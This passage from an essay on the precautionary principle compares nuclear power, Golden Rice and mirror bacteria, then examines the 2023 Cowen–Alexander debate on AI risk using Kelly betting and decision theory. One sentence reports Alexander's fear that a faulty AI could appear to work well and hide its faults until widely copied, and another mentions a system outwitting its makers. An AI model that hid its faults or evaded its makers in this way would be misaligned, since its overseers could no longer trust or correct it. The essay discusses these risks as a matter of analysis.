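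Sometimes people can learn only by trying something on a small scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company deciding whether to adopt AI now, wait or run a limited trial. In the model, the trial beats waiting whenever the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Weakened *E. coli* in a sealed laboratory gave biologists a trial of this kind, with a limited loss if they were wrong. Making a first mirror bacterium would not limit the loss in this way, because a single escape might be the disaster.

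Refusing to make mirror bacteria may be right even if nobody learns anything more. Suppose that success would raise the world's value only from 100 to 101, because chemists can make most of the useful molecules without them, while failure would still reduce it to 0. Going ahead would then need a better than 99 percent chance of success to break even.

That argument does not extend to mirror ribosomes or other research with real medical uses, where a delay would postpone the benefits and better evidence could change the decision. Some of that evidence would be fairly easy to get. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria would escape the immune system. Fady's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has listed experiments that could help settle such questions without bringing anyone closer to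 building a mirror organism. He told Ireland that checking the immune response "shouldn't be hard" for anyone with a laboratory and some funding.

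## Nuclear power and Golden Rice: what caution can cost

Biologists can give up mirror bacteria without losing much, but giving up nuclear power does more harm. A country that closes its reactors often burns more coal, and the smoke kills people even without an accident. Opponents of genetically modified Golden Rice may also have caused deaths by delaying it, though the evidence for that is weaker.

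### Coal in place of reactors

Burning coal releases fine particles that cause heart disease, strokes and lung disease. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), the NASA climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen estimated how many deaths the world's reactors had prevented. They supposed that fossil fuels had generated all the electricity that reactors produced between 1971 and 2009, then applied European estimates of the deaths caused per terawatt-hour (roughly a year's electricity for 300,000 homes). Those estimates are about 29 deaths for coal, about three for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power, counting mining, transport and accidents as well as pollution.

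They assumed that coal would have replaced about 95 percent of the nuclear electricity and gas the rest. Each terawatt-hour from a reactor then prevented about 27 deaths:

0.95 × 28.67 + 0.05 × 2.82 − 0.07 ≈ 27.3

Reactors produced about 66,000 terawatt-hours in those years, which works out to roughly 1.8 million deaths prevented. Kharecha and Hansen did the calculation country by country, with a higher figure for Chinese coal, and got 1.84 million. They estimated by the same method that nuclear power had caused about 4,900 deaths.

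The main weakness is the figure for coal, which could be about four times too high or too low. The total might therefore be anywhere from about 460,000 to more than seven million. Benjamin Sovacool and other critics also accused Kharecha and Hansen of treating nuclear power as the only real alternative to fossil fuels. The two denied this in a published *Response to comment*. They had argued in the original paper that coal was the realistic substitute for nuclear power, since most reactors date from before 1990, when suitable gas plants did not yet exist.

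The death toll from radiation is disputed too. As of 2006, a UN scientific committee could firmly attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. A group of UN agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people, and some estimates for all of Europe are in the tens of thousands. Even those estimates are far below the low end of the range for coal.

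A larger gap in Kharecha and Hansen's estimate is that it leaves out any deaths that might follow from the spread of bomb material, because nobody can put a meaningful number on them. The best-documented case for a feared technology therefore omits its worst possible consequence. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, and civilian reactors had raised the chance of such a war by one in 540, the expected deaths would cancel the whole gain of 1.84 million lives. The true increase may be much smaller, because most countries with nuclear weapons built them through dedicated military programmes.

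### Germany closes its reactors

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. About 250,000 Germans marched against nuclear power in the following weeks. Angela Merkel's government had recently agreed to keep newer reactors running into the 2030s. It now took eight older ones offline, and by May it had decided to close all seventeen by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

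Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, examined the ten closures up to 2017. They trained a computer model on hourly records of demand, weather, fuel prices and power station output, then used it to predict how much each station would have generated with and without the phase-out. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, the economists attributed 1,100 extra deaths a year to a roughly 12 percent rise in local air pollution. Valued at about $8 million per life, those deaths accounted for $8.7 billion of a total annual cost of $12.2 billion.

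Nobody can observe what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors, so the result depends on how accurate the model is. If the closures also pushed the country to build wind and solar farms faster, for example, the phase-out did less harm than a comparison of power stations suggests. In the version later published in a journal, Jarvis and colleagues substantially lowered their estimate of the annual cost, to between €3 billion and €8 billion. Deaths from pollution still made up most of that cost.

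Even the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost is hard to justify by the accidents avoided. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, with two very large releases of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident about every 700 years. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost about 21.5 trillion yen (€180 billion). Spread over 700 years, that is around €260 million a year, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for the phase-out. Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and German reactors may have been safer or less safe than average, but the accident estimate would have to be more than ten times too low for the accidents avoided to justify the phase-out's cost.

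### Japan keeps its reactors off

Japan shut down all its reactors after the accident and replaced their output with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died during very cold spells. In a 2019 working paper, the economists estimated that the higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, where 28 percent of the population lives.

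*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a Cato Institute brief, compares the estimated deaths from higher electricity prices after the nuclear shutdown with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation. If the rest of Japan responded to prices as the cities studied did, the shutdown killed more people in four years than the accident. This extrapolation is the study's main weakness, since homes, incomes and winters in the countryside differ from those in Tokyo or Osaka. But the estimate leaves out any deaths from the extra air pollution.

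The comparison with Fukushima is also not quite right, because closing reactors in 2012 could only prevent future accidents. If leaving the reactors on had carried a 10 percent chance of a second Fukushima within four years, which is a high guess, closing them would have saved about 136 expected lives and caused well over a thousand deaths. The shutdown therefore looks worse when compared with the accidents it could have prevented, unless people feared one much larger than Fukushima.

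Most deaths from the accident itself also came from caution. Officials hurriedly moved frail patients out of hospitals and nursing homes, and many died from the disruption. Some evacuation was clearly necessary, because nobody knew at first how much radiation would escape, but fear of radiation led to far more deaths than the radiation is likely to cause.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice containing beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, which the body turns into vitamin A. Many poor families in Asia eat little besides white rice, which has no beta-carotene. The World Health Organization has long estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that about half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

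The plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the first version of Golden Rice in 2000, but its grains held very little beta-carotene. In 2005 researchers at the seed company Syngenta swapped a daffodil gene for one from maize and raised the amount by up to 23 times.

Approval took much longer. PhilRice, the Philippine government institute that developed the local variety, lists favourable safety reviews in 2018 from Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States. The Philippines approved the rice as food in December 2019, and in July 2021 it became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially. Farmers in selected provinces had started planting by late 2022, according to *Philippines Continues Biotech Lead in Southeast Asia* (2022) by ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops.

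In October 2022 the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others asked the courts to stop Golden Rice. The Court of Appeals revoked its permit on 17 April 2024 because of a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects, Bautista reported in the *Philippine Daily Inquirer*. That August the court withdrew a wider restriction on genetically modified crops, which might have violated the right to due process, but the Inquirer reported that it kept the order against Golden Rice. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (Manila Bulletin, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force.

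The court's wording resembles the Rio Declaration's, but the declaration only forbids governments to use uncertainty as an excuse to postpone protection. The Court of Appeals treated uncertainty as enough reason to stop a crop that several regulators had already reviewed. No new crop could meet a demand for full certainty, not even the ordinary varieties that breeders release every year.

ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that Philippine regulators approved another modified rice, rich in iron and zinc, for planting in April 2026. MASIPAG wants that one suspended too. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), the network complains of weak risk assessment and monitoring, and argues that malnutrition comes from poverty, rising prices and falling real wages, which no "techno-fix" will cure. MASIPAG is probably right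 about the causes, but children who lack vitamin A this year can't wait for wages to rise, which is why many governments already hand out vitamin capsules and fortify food.

### How much did the delay cost?

In the best-known estimate, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade by not introducing Golden Rice. Like Arrow and Fisher, they started from the value of waiting. Waiting made sense for India only if its government believed the rice carried other costs of at least $199 million a year, and Wesseler and Zilberman took that sum as a measure of the opposition's power.

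Their estimate assumes that India could have had a usable crop from the early 2000s, which is disputed. Potrykus wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that the rice had been ready in the laboratory by 1999, and he blamed the regulation of genetic engineering for the death and blindness of thousands of children and young mothers. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that opponents had not been the main obstacle, because breeders still did not have a variety that grew well enough. The International Rice Research Institute, which led the breeding, had reported in 2014 that the rice yielded less in its trials than comparable local varieties.

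The record partly supports both accounts. The improved version with a maize gene did not exist until 2005, so much of the first five years was ordinary research. Regulators approve one genetic insertion at a time, which forced the breeders to commit to one early. When it stunted the plants, they had to repeat years of work with another. Corpuz (2018), in *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, notes that Philippine safety applications were taking unusually long. But the field tests of the final version were not harvested until October 2019, according to the 2020 edition by Corpuz, and Bedford (2020), in *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual*, reports further delays during the COVID-19 pandemic.

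The figure of 1.4 million is therefore closer to an upper limit on the harm done by regulation or protest than to a count of it. The period since April 2024 is a clearer case, because a court stopped farmers who already had the seed and a permit to plant it. Nobody seems to have estimated the resulting harm, which may be modest because little of the rice had reached consumers.

### Deaths without names

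The firefighters who died at Chernobyl have graves and a memorial, but nobody can name a German who died because a reactor closed. More than 900,000 people die in Germany every year, and 1,100 more would add about one death for every 800. Each of those people died of a heart attack, a stroke or a lung disease that might have killed them anyway. Researchers can detect the extra deaths only by comparing Germany with a model of the country in which the reactors stayed open.

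The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that people will send money for one little girl who needs an operation, but few will shed a tear over a report that worse hospitals will cause slightly more deaths. Similarly, an official who approves a reactor that melts down may face an inquiry, but one who closes a safe reactor will never meet the families of people killed by the added pollution. Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which more than 81 percent of German residents supported the nuclear phase-out. They suggest that people overestimate the danger of accidents and that pollution is less noticeable.

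Too little caution also has anonymous victims, such as the children harmed by leaded petrol. And since nobody can check the victims' names, anyone can claim that delaying a favourite technology caused a large number of deaths. The German estimate deserves more trust than the Indian one because the reactors were already running and there are hourly records for the coal stations that replaced them. There are no such records to support estimates of the lives that a future technology would have saved.

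### Aaronson's warning and Alexander's reply

In March 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, used nuclear power as a warning to people who wanted to stop AI. He wrote that activists in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world from meltdowns, waste and weapons. In his view, they tied nuclear power up in bureaucracy and drove up its cost, which forced the world to rely more on fossil fuels and helped cause the climate crisis. "They weren't saving the human future; they were destroying it," he wrote. His point was that sincere people with frightening stories had been badly wrong before, though he did not think AI was harmless and said he might accept a 2 percent chance of catastrophe.

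Aaronson gives the activists too much credit for the result. High interest rates, construction overruns and slower growth in demand after the 1973 oil crisis also stopped many reactor projects. France, which had its own protests, went on to get about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. The studies of coal and pollution measure the value of nuclear power, not how much of it the protesters prevented. Still, in Germany public fear clearly drove the political decision, and that decision did harm.

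In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander agreed that fear of nuclear power had caused far more deaths than nuclear power would have, and he thought the same was true of excessive ethical review in medicine. But he argued that people may still judge a particular case on its own evidence. If Osama bin Laden were building a laboratory for superviruses, he could not defend it by saying that most fears about progress had turned out to be exaggerated.

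Alexander knew that opponents of every technology think theirs is the exception, so he added an argument from gambling. In his example, you have $1,000 and can bet as much of your money as you like on a coin flip, double or nothing, once a day. You guess right 75 percent of the time, so every dollar you stake becomes $1.50 on average. Staking everything each day still seems a mistake, because you would have about a 76 percent chance of losing it all within five flips.

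| Stake on each flip | Average result | Most likely result | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,002.50 | $1,003 | None |
| Half of what you have | $3,052 | $2,531 | None |
| Everything | $7,594 | $0 | 76% |

Staking everything has by far the best average because 24 percent of gamblers win all five flips and hold $32,000 each. The other 76 percent are broke. After 50 flips, only about one gambler in 1.8 million would have anything left, though the average would be even higher.

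John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out the best stake for a long series of such bets in 1956. In the long run you win three flips out of every four. If you stake a fraction *f* of your money each time, four typical flips multiply it by

(1 + *f*)³ × (1 − *f*)

With a stake of 40 percent this comes to 1.65, with 50 percent 1.69, with 60 percent 1.64, and with 100 percent zero. The best stake is 50 percent. For any double-or-nothing bet, the best stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 0.75 − 0.25.

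Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets, and that society should nearly always take them when it is risking much less than everything. The world survived its losses on leaded petrol and CFCs, but betting on a technology that could destroy the world risks everything. If people try ten things like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, a few people die in accidents and everybody else is better off. If they try ten things like AI with the same odds, everyone dies unless all ten go well, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening and would bring unimaginable abundance.

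### Does the Kelly rule apply to AI?

Several readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Kelly's rule is compatible with expected value. The rule maximises expected value for someone who values money logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same and a halving hurts as much as a doubling helps. Someone who values each extra dollar equally should stake everything on every flip, however likely ruin becomes. People who discuss catastrophic risk disagree about whether the value of humanity's future is more like the first case or the second.

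Taken literally, the logarithm is also too strict. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no gain could justify any chance of losing everything. Alexander himself guesses that the first vaccination had about a one in 100 billion chance of producing a germ that killed everybody, and he doesn't think people should have refused it.

The rule also doesn't settle a single gamble that can't be split into smaller bets, because the chance of success required depends on how the outcomes are valued, and Kelly's mathematics doesn't determine that. The earlier project would either turn a world worth 100 into one worth 200 or ruin it. By expected value, it breaks even at a 50 percent chance of success. With logarithmic value and ruin at zero, only certain success is enough. If ruin counts as 1 instead, the project needs about an 87 percent chance, and if it counts as a millionth, about 96 percent.

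Part of Alexander's argument does not depend on the logarithm. The total risk of ruin grows as people keep taking chances. If each of 50 successive AI systems carried a 1 percent chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of getting through all 50 would be about 60 percent. A developer who judged each system separately might find each risk tolerable.

Other readers objected that refusing to bet is also dangerous. One imagined a 10 percent chance that nuclear war destroys civilisation within a century, and thought a one in a million risk from AI hardly mattered by comparison. That follows only if AI would make the war less likely. If AI halved the danger to 5 percent, building it would improve the odds of survival as long as its own risk was below about 5.3 percent, because 0.947 × 0.95 is roughly 0.90, the chance of surviving without it. If AI left the danger of war unchanged, any risk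 it brought would add to the total, and if it made war more likely, the total would be higher still.

Another reader called refusal the real all-in bet, because only building can be done gradually. But refusal seems to keep the choice open, as long as a country keeps the people and knowledge it would need to build later. Germany is a warning that the option can be lost, because reactors are hard to bring back once engineers have started dismantling them.

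The same reader was right that building is a matter of degree. Others noted that AI research consists of many projects, and that Kelly's rule would let people raise their stakes as the early ones succeeded. That works for reactors, whose faults tend to appear one plant at a time. Alexander fears that a faulty AI would seem to work well and hide its faults until there were millions of copies, in which case early successes would be a poor reason to bet more.

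## Does total uncertainty favour going ahead? The dispute of 2023 and the logic of symmetric scenarios

The gambler in Scott Alexander's example knows that he guesses right 75 percent of the time. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for advanced AI, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from that ignorance. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead despite deep uncertainty. Alexander called the argument a fallacy. Their exchange reflects an older philosophical question of whether a good scenario and a bad one cancel out when people know equally little about both.

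### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen starts from how badly people have predicted the effects of earlier technologies. When printing began, nobody really knew what it would change. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen suggests it contributed to the religious wars of the seventeenth century. He thinks anyone replaying history would still take the press "in a heartbeat". He also thinks people were right to use fire, though its effects were just as unpredictable.

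Cowen concluded that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. In his view, the correct response is "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one where AI kills everyone. He also distrusts pessimism about AI. He thinks people become gloomier the longer they argue about it, because destruction can be described in one word ("boom!"), while nobody can describe how a complicated future would hold together.

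Cowen expected readers to ask whether they should board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answered that nobody can stay on the ground. Americans had lived through decades of relative safety and slow technological change, and he thought that period was ending with or without AI. The remaining question was whether people would get anything in return for the upheaval. In his view, AI could make intelligence widely available, help with other threats to human survival and keep the United States ahead of China. He supported alignment research and had funded some of it, but he wanted society to "take the plunge".

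The printing press is a weaker precedent for building advanced AI than it seems. Cowen judges it by how it turned out, but a good outcome does not make a decision responsible. Printing also could not have killed everyone, so people would have survived to deal with the consequences.

His point about storytelling is better, because a disaster isn't likely just because it is easy to imagine. But the same is true of the hopes. "AI cures all disease" is nearly as short a story as "boom", and nobody can describe the steps that would lead to it. If destroying things really is easier than creating them, that is also a reason to think disaster is more likely, as well as easier to describe.

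### Alexander's three reconstructions

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander reduced Cowen's argument to the claim that nobody has any idea what will happen, so it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent, so he thought people would probably survive, but he did not think uncertainty could be the reason. He could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three possible versions.

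The first uses base rates, or how often something has happened in similar cases. Things that kill all of humanity are extremely rare, so without strong evidence people should assume that AI won't. The forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that the base rate for human extinction is zero and that any estimate should start there. Alexander answered that if astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, nobody would feel safe merely because no starship had ever killed anyone.

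Alexander also showed how easily people can choose a base rate that gives the answer they want. Of roughly a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times in human evolution, and each time the earlier one disappeared, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. The comparison with evolution is poor, because no earlier species designed its successor and some may have evolved into it. His point was that neither comparison settles the question without an argument for using it.

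Even taken at face value, the record of inventions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of a hundred inventions had carried a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. The record also has the survivorship bias that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the case for colliders.

Alexander's second version counts possible futures and treats each as equally likely, so if extinction is one of a hundred, its chance is 1 percent. For example, the aliens in the starship might want to study people, convert them to a religion, buy uranium, settle on Venus or kill everyone. By this reasoning, anyone could lower the estimated chance of extinction just by thinking of more harmless possibilities.

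The last version treats anything unproved as having no chance of happening. Alexander compared it to doctors saying, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, that there was no evidence the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, and the virus did spread that way. Robert Kehoe had defended leaded petrol in much the same way.

Cowen accepted that there was some chance of extinction. He called it a "distant possibility", and Alexander complained that this could mean anything from 1 to 33 percent. A November column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) also opposed slowing AI down, but conceded that zero was "obviously not the right answer". In another column, Cowen (2023) questioned whether the pessimists believed their own forecasts. He had asked whether they had changed their investments to match, and nearly all said no, although they could have bet on turbulent markets or given their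 money away. Their answers are some evidence that they were less sure than they sounded, or expected the disaster later, but not evidence about the risk from AI.

### Dividing up the future

Counting futures fails because the answer depends on how someone divides them up. The rule behind it, the principle of indifference, gives outcomes equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of taking a book from a shelf where every cover has a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is one half. If they are red, blue, yellow and so on, the chance is one divided by the number of colours, and nobody can say what that number is, since turquoise may or may not count as a separate colour.

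The same rule can produce almost any risk of extinction from AI.

| Possible futures, treated as equally likely | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Extinction; survival | 50% |
| Extinction; life much as now; abundance | 33% |
| Extinction by disease; extinction by war; extinction by runaway AI; survival | 75% |
| Extinction; 99 different ways of surviving | 1% |

Alexander's own default has this fault too. He wrote that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 percent. But if someone knows only that bloxors come in one colour, this rule gives red, blue and green 50 percent each. That adds up to 150 percent, which is impossible, so total ignorance supports 50 percent no better than it supports 1 percent.

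Cowen is right that any detailed story about the future is improbable, but "everyone dies" covers every detailed story that ends that way, whatever the cause. If a hundred detailed futures each have a 1 percent chance and 20 of them end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 20 percent. The only way to find out how many end in extinction is to examine them, which is the kind of argument Cowen wanted people to avoid.

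### When the precaution might cause the catastrophe

When we don't know what will happen, one possible disaster might offset another, even though our ignorance makes neither improbable. The philosopher Neil Manson used this idea to argue against precaution in 2002, borrowing an old reply to the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal. Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God, because even a small chance of eternal bliss outweighs any earthly loss. Critics answered that there might be many gods, and that one of them might punish people who believed for that reason.

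*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains that Manson's target was the "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. But the remedy might also lead to catastrophe. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017), a workshop draft, repeats Manson's example, in which cuts to greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarists come to power and a nuclear war follows.

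The social theorist Jon Elster described a similar case in *Pascal and decision theory* (2003). He supposes that a plausible model of the atmosphere shows that burning fossil fuels could end in human extinction. It seems to follow that people must cut back drastically, whatever the benefits of the fuel. But he calls this conclusion "too quick", because a plausible model of society might also show that cutting back could cause economic collapse, nuclear war and a nuclear winter that kills everyone. The case for stopping AI has the same structure, because without advanced AI, humanity might die out in a pandemic that AI would have prevented.

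Rendall thinks such ties occur only if the stakes are infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so an infinitely bad outcome would count just as much at one in a billion as at one in two. He cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who observed that a person who ignores Pascal's wager and goes for a hamburger still has some chance of ending up a believer, so going for the hamburger has infinite expected value too. Human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so probabilities still matter. Rendall argues that high emissions are much more likely than emissions cuts to ruin the world, because scientists understand how greenhouse gases do their damage. Neither story about AI is as well supported, but the two need not be equally probable.

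Other defenders of precaution reply that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal in practice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they cite the European Environment Agency's case histories as evidence. But this evidence is weak, because the collection is biased towards warnings that came true.

In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) uses the many-gods objection against people who campaign against threats to human survival. If a possible end of the world justifies almost any expense, the first threat anyone thinks of could use up all the money available for the others. Häggström had answered that the threats he worries about have better support than the claims of rival religions. Munthe replied that this requires a cut-off for how much support is enough, and that any cut-off looks arbitrary. This is a serious problem for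 unlimited precaution, but less so for moderate precautions, because their advocates can compare how well supported the dangers on each side are without an exact cut-off.

### Hansson's two tests

Hansson calls an argument that relies only on what could happen a "mere possibility argument". Some of these are sound. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and puts it to his head for fun, "it might be loaded" is reason enough to stop him. But people can invent such arguments without limit, since almost any act could start a quarrel that ends in war. Hansson warns against considering only possibilities that somebody has already raised, and against noticing only those that suit one's own side. He proposes two tests as a remedy.

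The *test of alternative effects* is to check whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Critics of nanotechnology feared flying robots the size of insects, because armies could attack with them. But armies could also use them to gather better intelligence, which might make war less likely.

The *test of alternative causes* is whether the result is just as plausible without the action. Critics said nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but almost any useful technology might do that. Supporters said nanotechnology could turn seawater into fresh water cheaply, but so might biotechnology. Neither result is a reason to single out nanotechnology.

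An alternative counts as "just as plausible" if nobody can tell which possibility is more plausible, but not if there is evidence against it. Hansson adds in a footnote that when two possibilities matter equally, the original argument fails but the opposite conclusion does not follow. So if an argument for stopping fails because of such a tie, that is not itself a reason to go ahead.

Both tests apply to the argument that superintelligence could cause extinction, so nobody should build it. Superintelligence could also save humanity from extinction, for example by stopping an engineered pandemic. This matches the loss more closely than curing all disease would, because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, while people cured of disease would still die eventually of something else. As long as causing and preventing extinction are both bare possibilities, the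 argument fails the test.

It is stronger on alternative causes. Humanity could also die out without AI, but building AI leaves the other dangers in place unless the AI removes them. It also creates the possibility of a system that outwits its makers and pursues goals they never intended.

The claim that people should build superintelligence because it could cure all disease also fails the test of alternative effects. A system that understands biology well enough to cure every disease could also help someone design a new one that kills everyone. On alternative causes, the claim resembles the one about fresh water. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without AI, and less powerful AI tools might help cure many other diseases. Nobody knows whether they could cure them all, so the only benefit unique to superintelligence may be curing diseases sooner.

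Cowen's answer about the plane is an informal version of the test of alternative causes, since he argued that upheaval was coming with or without AI. This works against people who object to AI only because it will overturn their way of life, but not against people who fear extinction, because Cowen gave no reason to think extinction just as likely without AI. Alexander did not address the claim that upheaval was coming anyway, although it best explains why Cowen wanted to go ahead.

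"AI could kill everyone" and "AI could cure everyone" each fail at least one test, so neither should be the basis for a decision until someone adds evidence, as physicists did for colliders using cosmic rays.

### Which kinds of ignorance cancel out

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are almost entirely clueless about the consequences of what they do. Greaves gives the example of someone who stops to help an old woman across the road. The delay changes when both of them pass other people, which alters those people's journeys by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a tiny delay can change which child they conceive. One of the resulting descendants might be a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century.

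Such effects do not fade over time, and the good and bad ones do not actually cancel out. If each is as likely to be good as bad, they add up like a series of coin tosses, in which the gap between the number of heads and the number of tails tends to grow. The gap averages about eight after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000.

But the possibility of the dictator needn't affect the decision to help, because walking past is just as likely to produce him. For every story about what helping might cause, there is a matching story about not helping, and no evidence favours either. The two cancel out in expected value, even though the actual effects won't. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks the principle of indifference works here, as it does for a coin when all someone knows is that it has two sides.

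*Complex cluelessness*, by contrast, arises when the serious arguments on each side rest on different evidence, rather than mirroring each other, and nobody knows how to weigh them. For example, charity evaluators have good data on how many children mosquito nets save from malaria. But saving children also affects the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Greaves argues that no sensible rule requires people to give each side 50 percent merely because the debate is inconclusive.

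In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), the philosopher Yim rejects the distinction and argues that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. If Yim is right, the possible good and bad effects may not cancel out even in the easy cases.

Ignorance about AI is complex in Greaves's sense. The case for expecting disaster depends on how hard it is to give a system the right goals and to notice when it has the wrong ones. The case for expecting rapid cures depends partly on how much a shortage of ideas, rather than slow trials on patients, holds back medicine. Because the two cases rest on different considerations, they do not cancel simply because both are speculative.

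One idea Greaves tentatively explores is that someone in this position could use a range of probabilities instead of choosing one. In the earlier gamble, a project turns a world worth 100 into one worth either 200 or 0. If the chance of success could be anything from 30 to 70 percent, going ahead has an expected value between 60 and 140, compared with 100 for staying put. A lenient rule permits any option unless another is better at every probability in the range, so it permits both. Under a strict rule, an option is forbidden if another is better at even one probability in the range, which rules out both. Neither rule favours going ahead. Greaves also allows that people may have to settle on a single probability, in which case the decision depends on the one they choose.

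### Is ruin worse than success is good?

Even if the odds were equal, ruin might deserve more weight than success. One argument is that after ruin, nobody can correct the mistake. Like other kinds of option value, the ability to correct mistakes matters most when people expect to learn something by waiting. Its loss is also easy to count twice. If the value of 0 assigned to ruin in the gamble already reflects the loss of everything humanity would have achieved, including by correcting its mistakes, ruin needs no further penalty.

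Another argument is that a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. A second million dollars usually changes someone's life less than the first, and economists often represent this with a curve such as the square root. The present world then scores √100, or 10. Success scores √200, about 14.1, and ruin scores 0. At even odds, the gamble's average score is

0.5 × 14.1 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 7.1

which is also the score of a world worth 50, since √50 is about 7.1. Someone who values outcomes this way would therefore find the gamble no better than a certain loss of half of everything. To break even at the same odds, success would have to score 20, which means a world worth 400. If success stays at 200, its chance has to rise from 50 to about 71 percent.

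The curve suits money better than lives. A cure is worth as much to the millionth patient as to the first, so saving twice as many people seems twice as good. The philosopher Lara Buchak's approach does not need the curve. In her view, a reasonable person may give the worst outcomes more weight than their probability would justify. Someone who gives the better outcome of an even gamble a weight of a quarter instead of a half would value this gamble at 0.25 × 200, which is again 50.

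In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that avoiding risk in this way is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown odds. That seems right for AI, because the odds are unknown both if people build it and if they don't. But the theory does not determine how cautious to be, and a person who gives ruin no extra weight has not miscalculated.

### Jonas's rule

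The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a simpler way to break the tie. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), he wrote that people should heed the "prophecy of doom" more than the "prophecy of bliss". He was writing about technologies powerful enough to destroy humanity, and he wanted the rule to hold even when the hopes were as well founded as the fears.

Turner and Hartzell object that Jonas never said how much more heed to give predictions of doom. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Harris and Søren Holm argued that systematically discounting evidence on one side would distort people's beliefs. Rendall answers that Jonas was recommending how to act, not what to believe. People buy fire insurance, for example, without believing that their house will burn down.

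Rendall also imagines a doctor choosing between two drugs for a patient with moderate acne. The first will relieve the acne but not cure it. The second has a 90 percent chance of curing it and a 10 percent chance of killing the patient. The doctor can believe that the second drug would probably turn out best and still be right to prescribe the first. The example is convincing because acne is not very serious. If the patient were dying of cancer and the first drug only eased the pain, the second would probably be the better choice. How far to follow Jonas therefore depends on how bad things would be without taking the risk.

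Jonas's rule also depends on which fears deserve attention. He limited it to "well-grounded possibilities of disaster" and excluded "mere fearful fantasies". But Rendall notes that Jonas counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats, and Germany's nuclear phase-out suggests that acting on that fear can kill people. Rendall would keep the rule for a small number of truly apocalyptic dangers, such as nuclear war. Deciding whether AI is one of them requires evidence that the rule does not provide.

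### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify exactly when a decision should be based on the worst case. He adapted John Rawls's conditions for using the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Mirror bacteria meet these conditions much better than superintelligence does.
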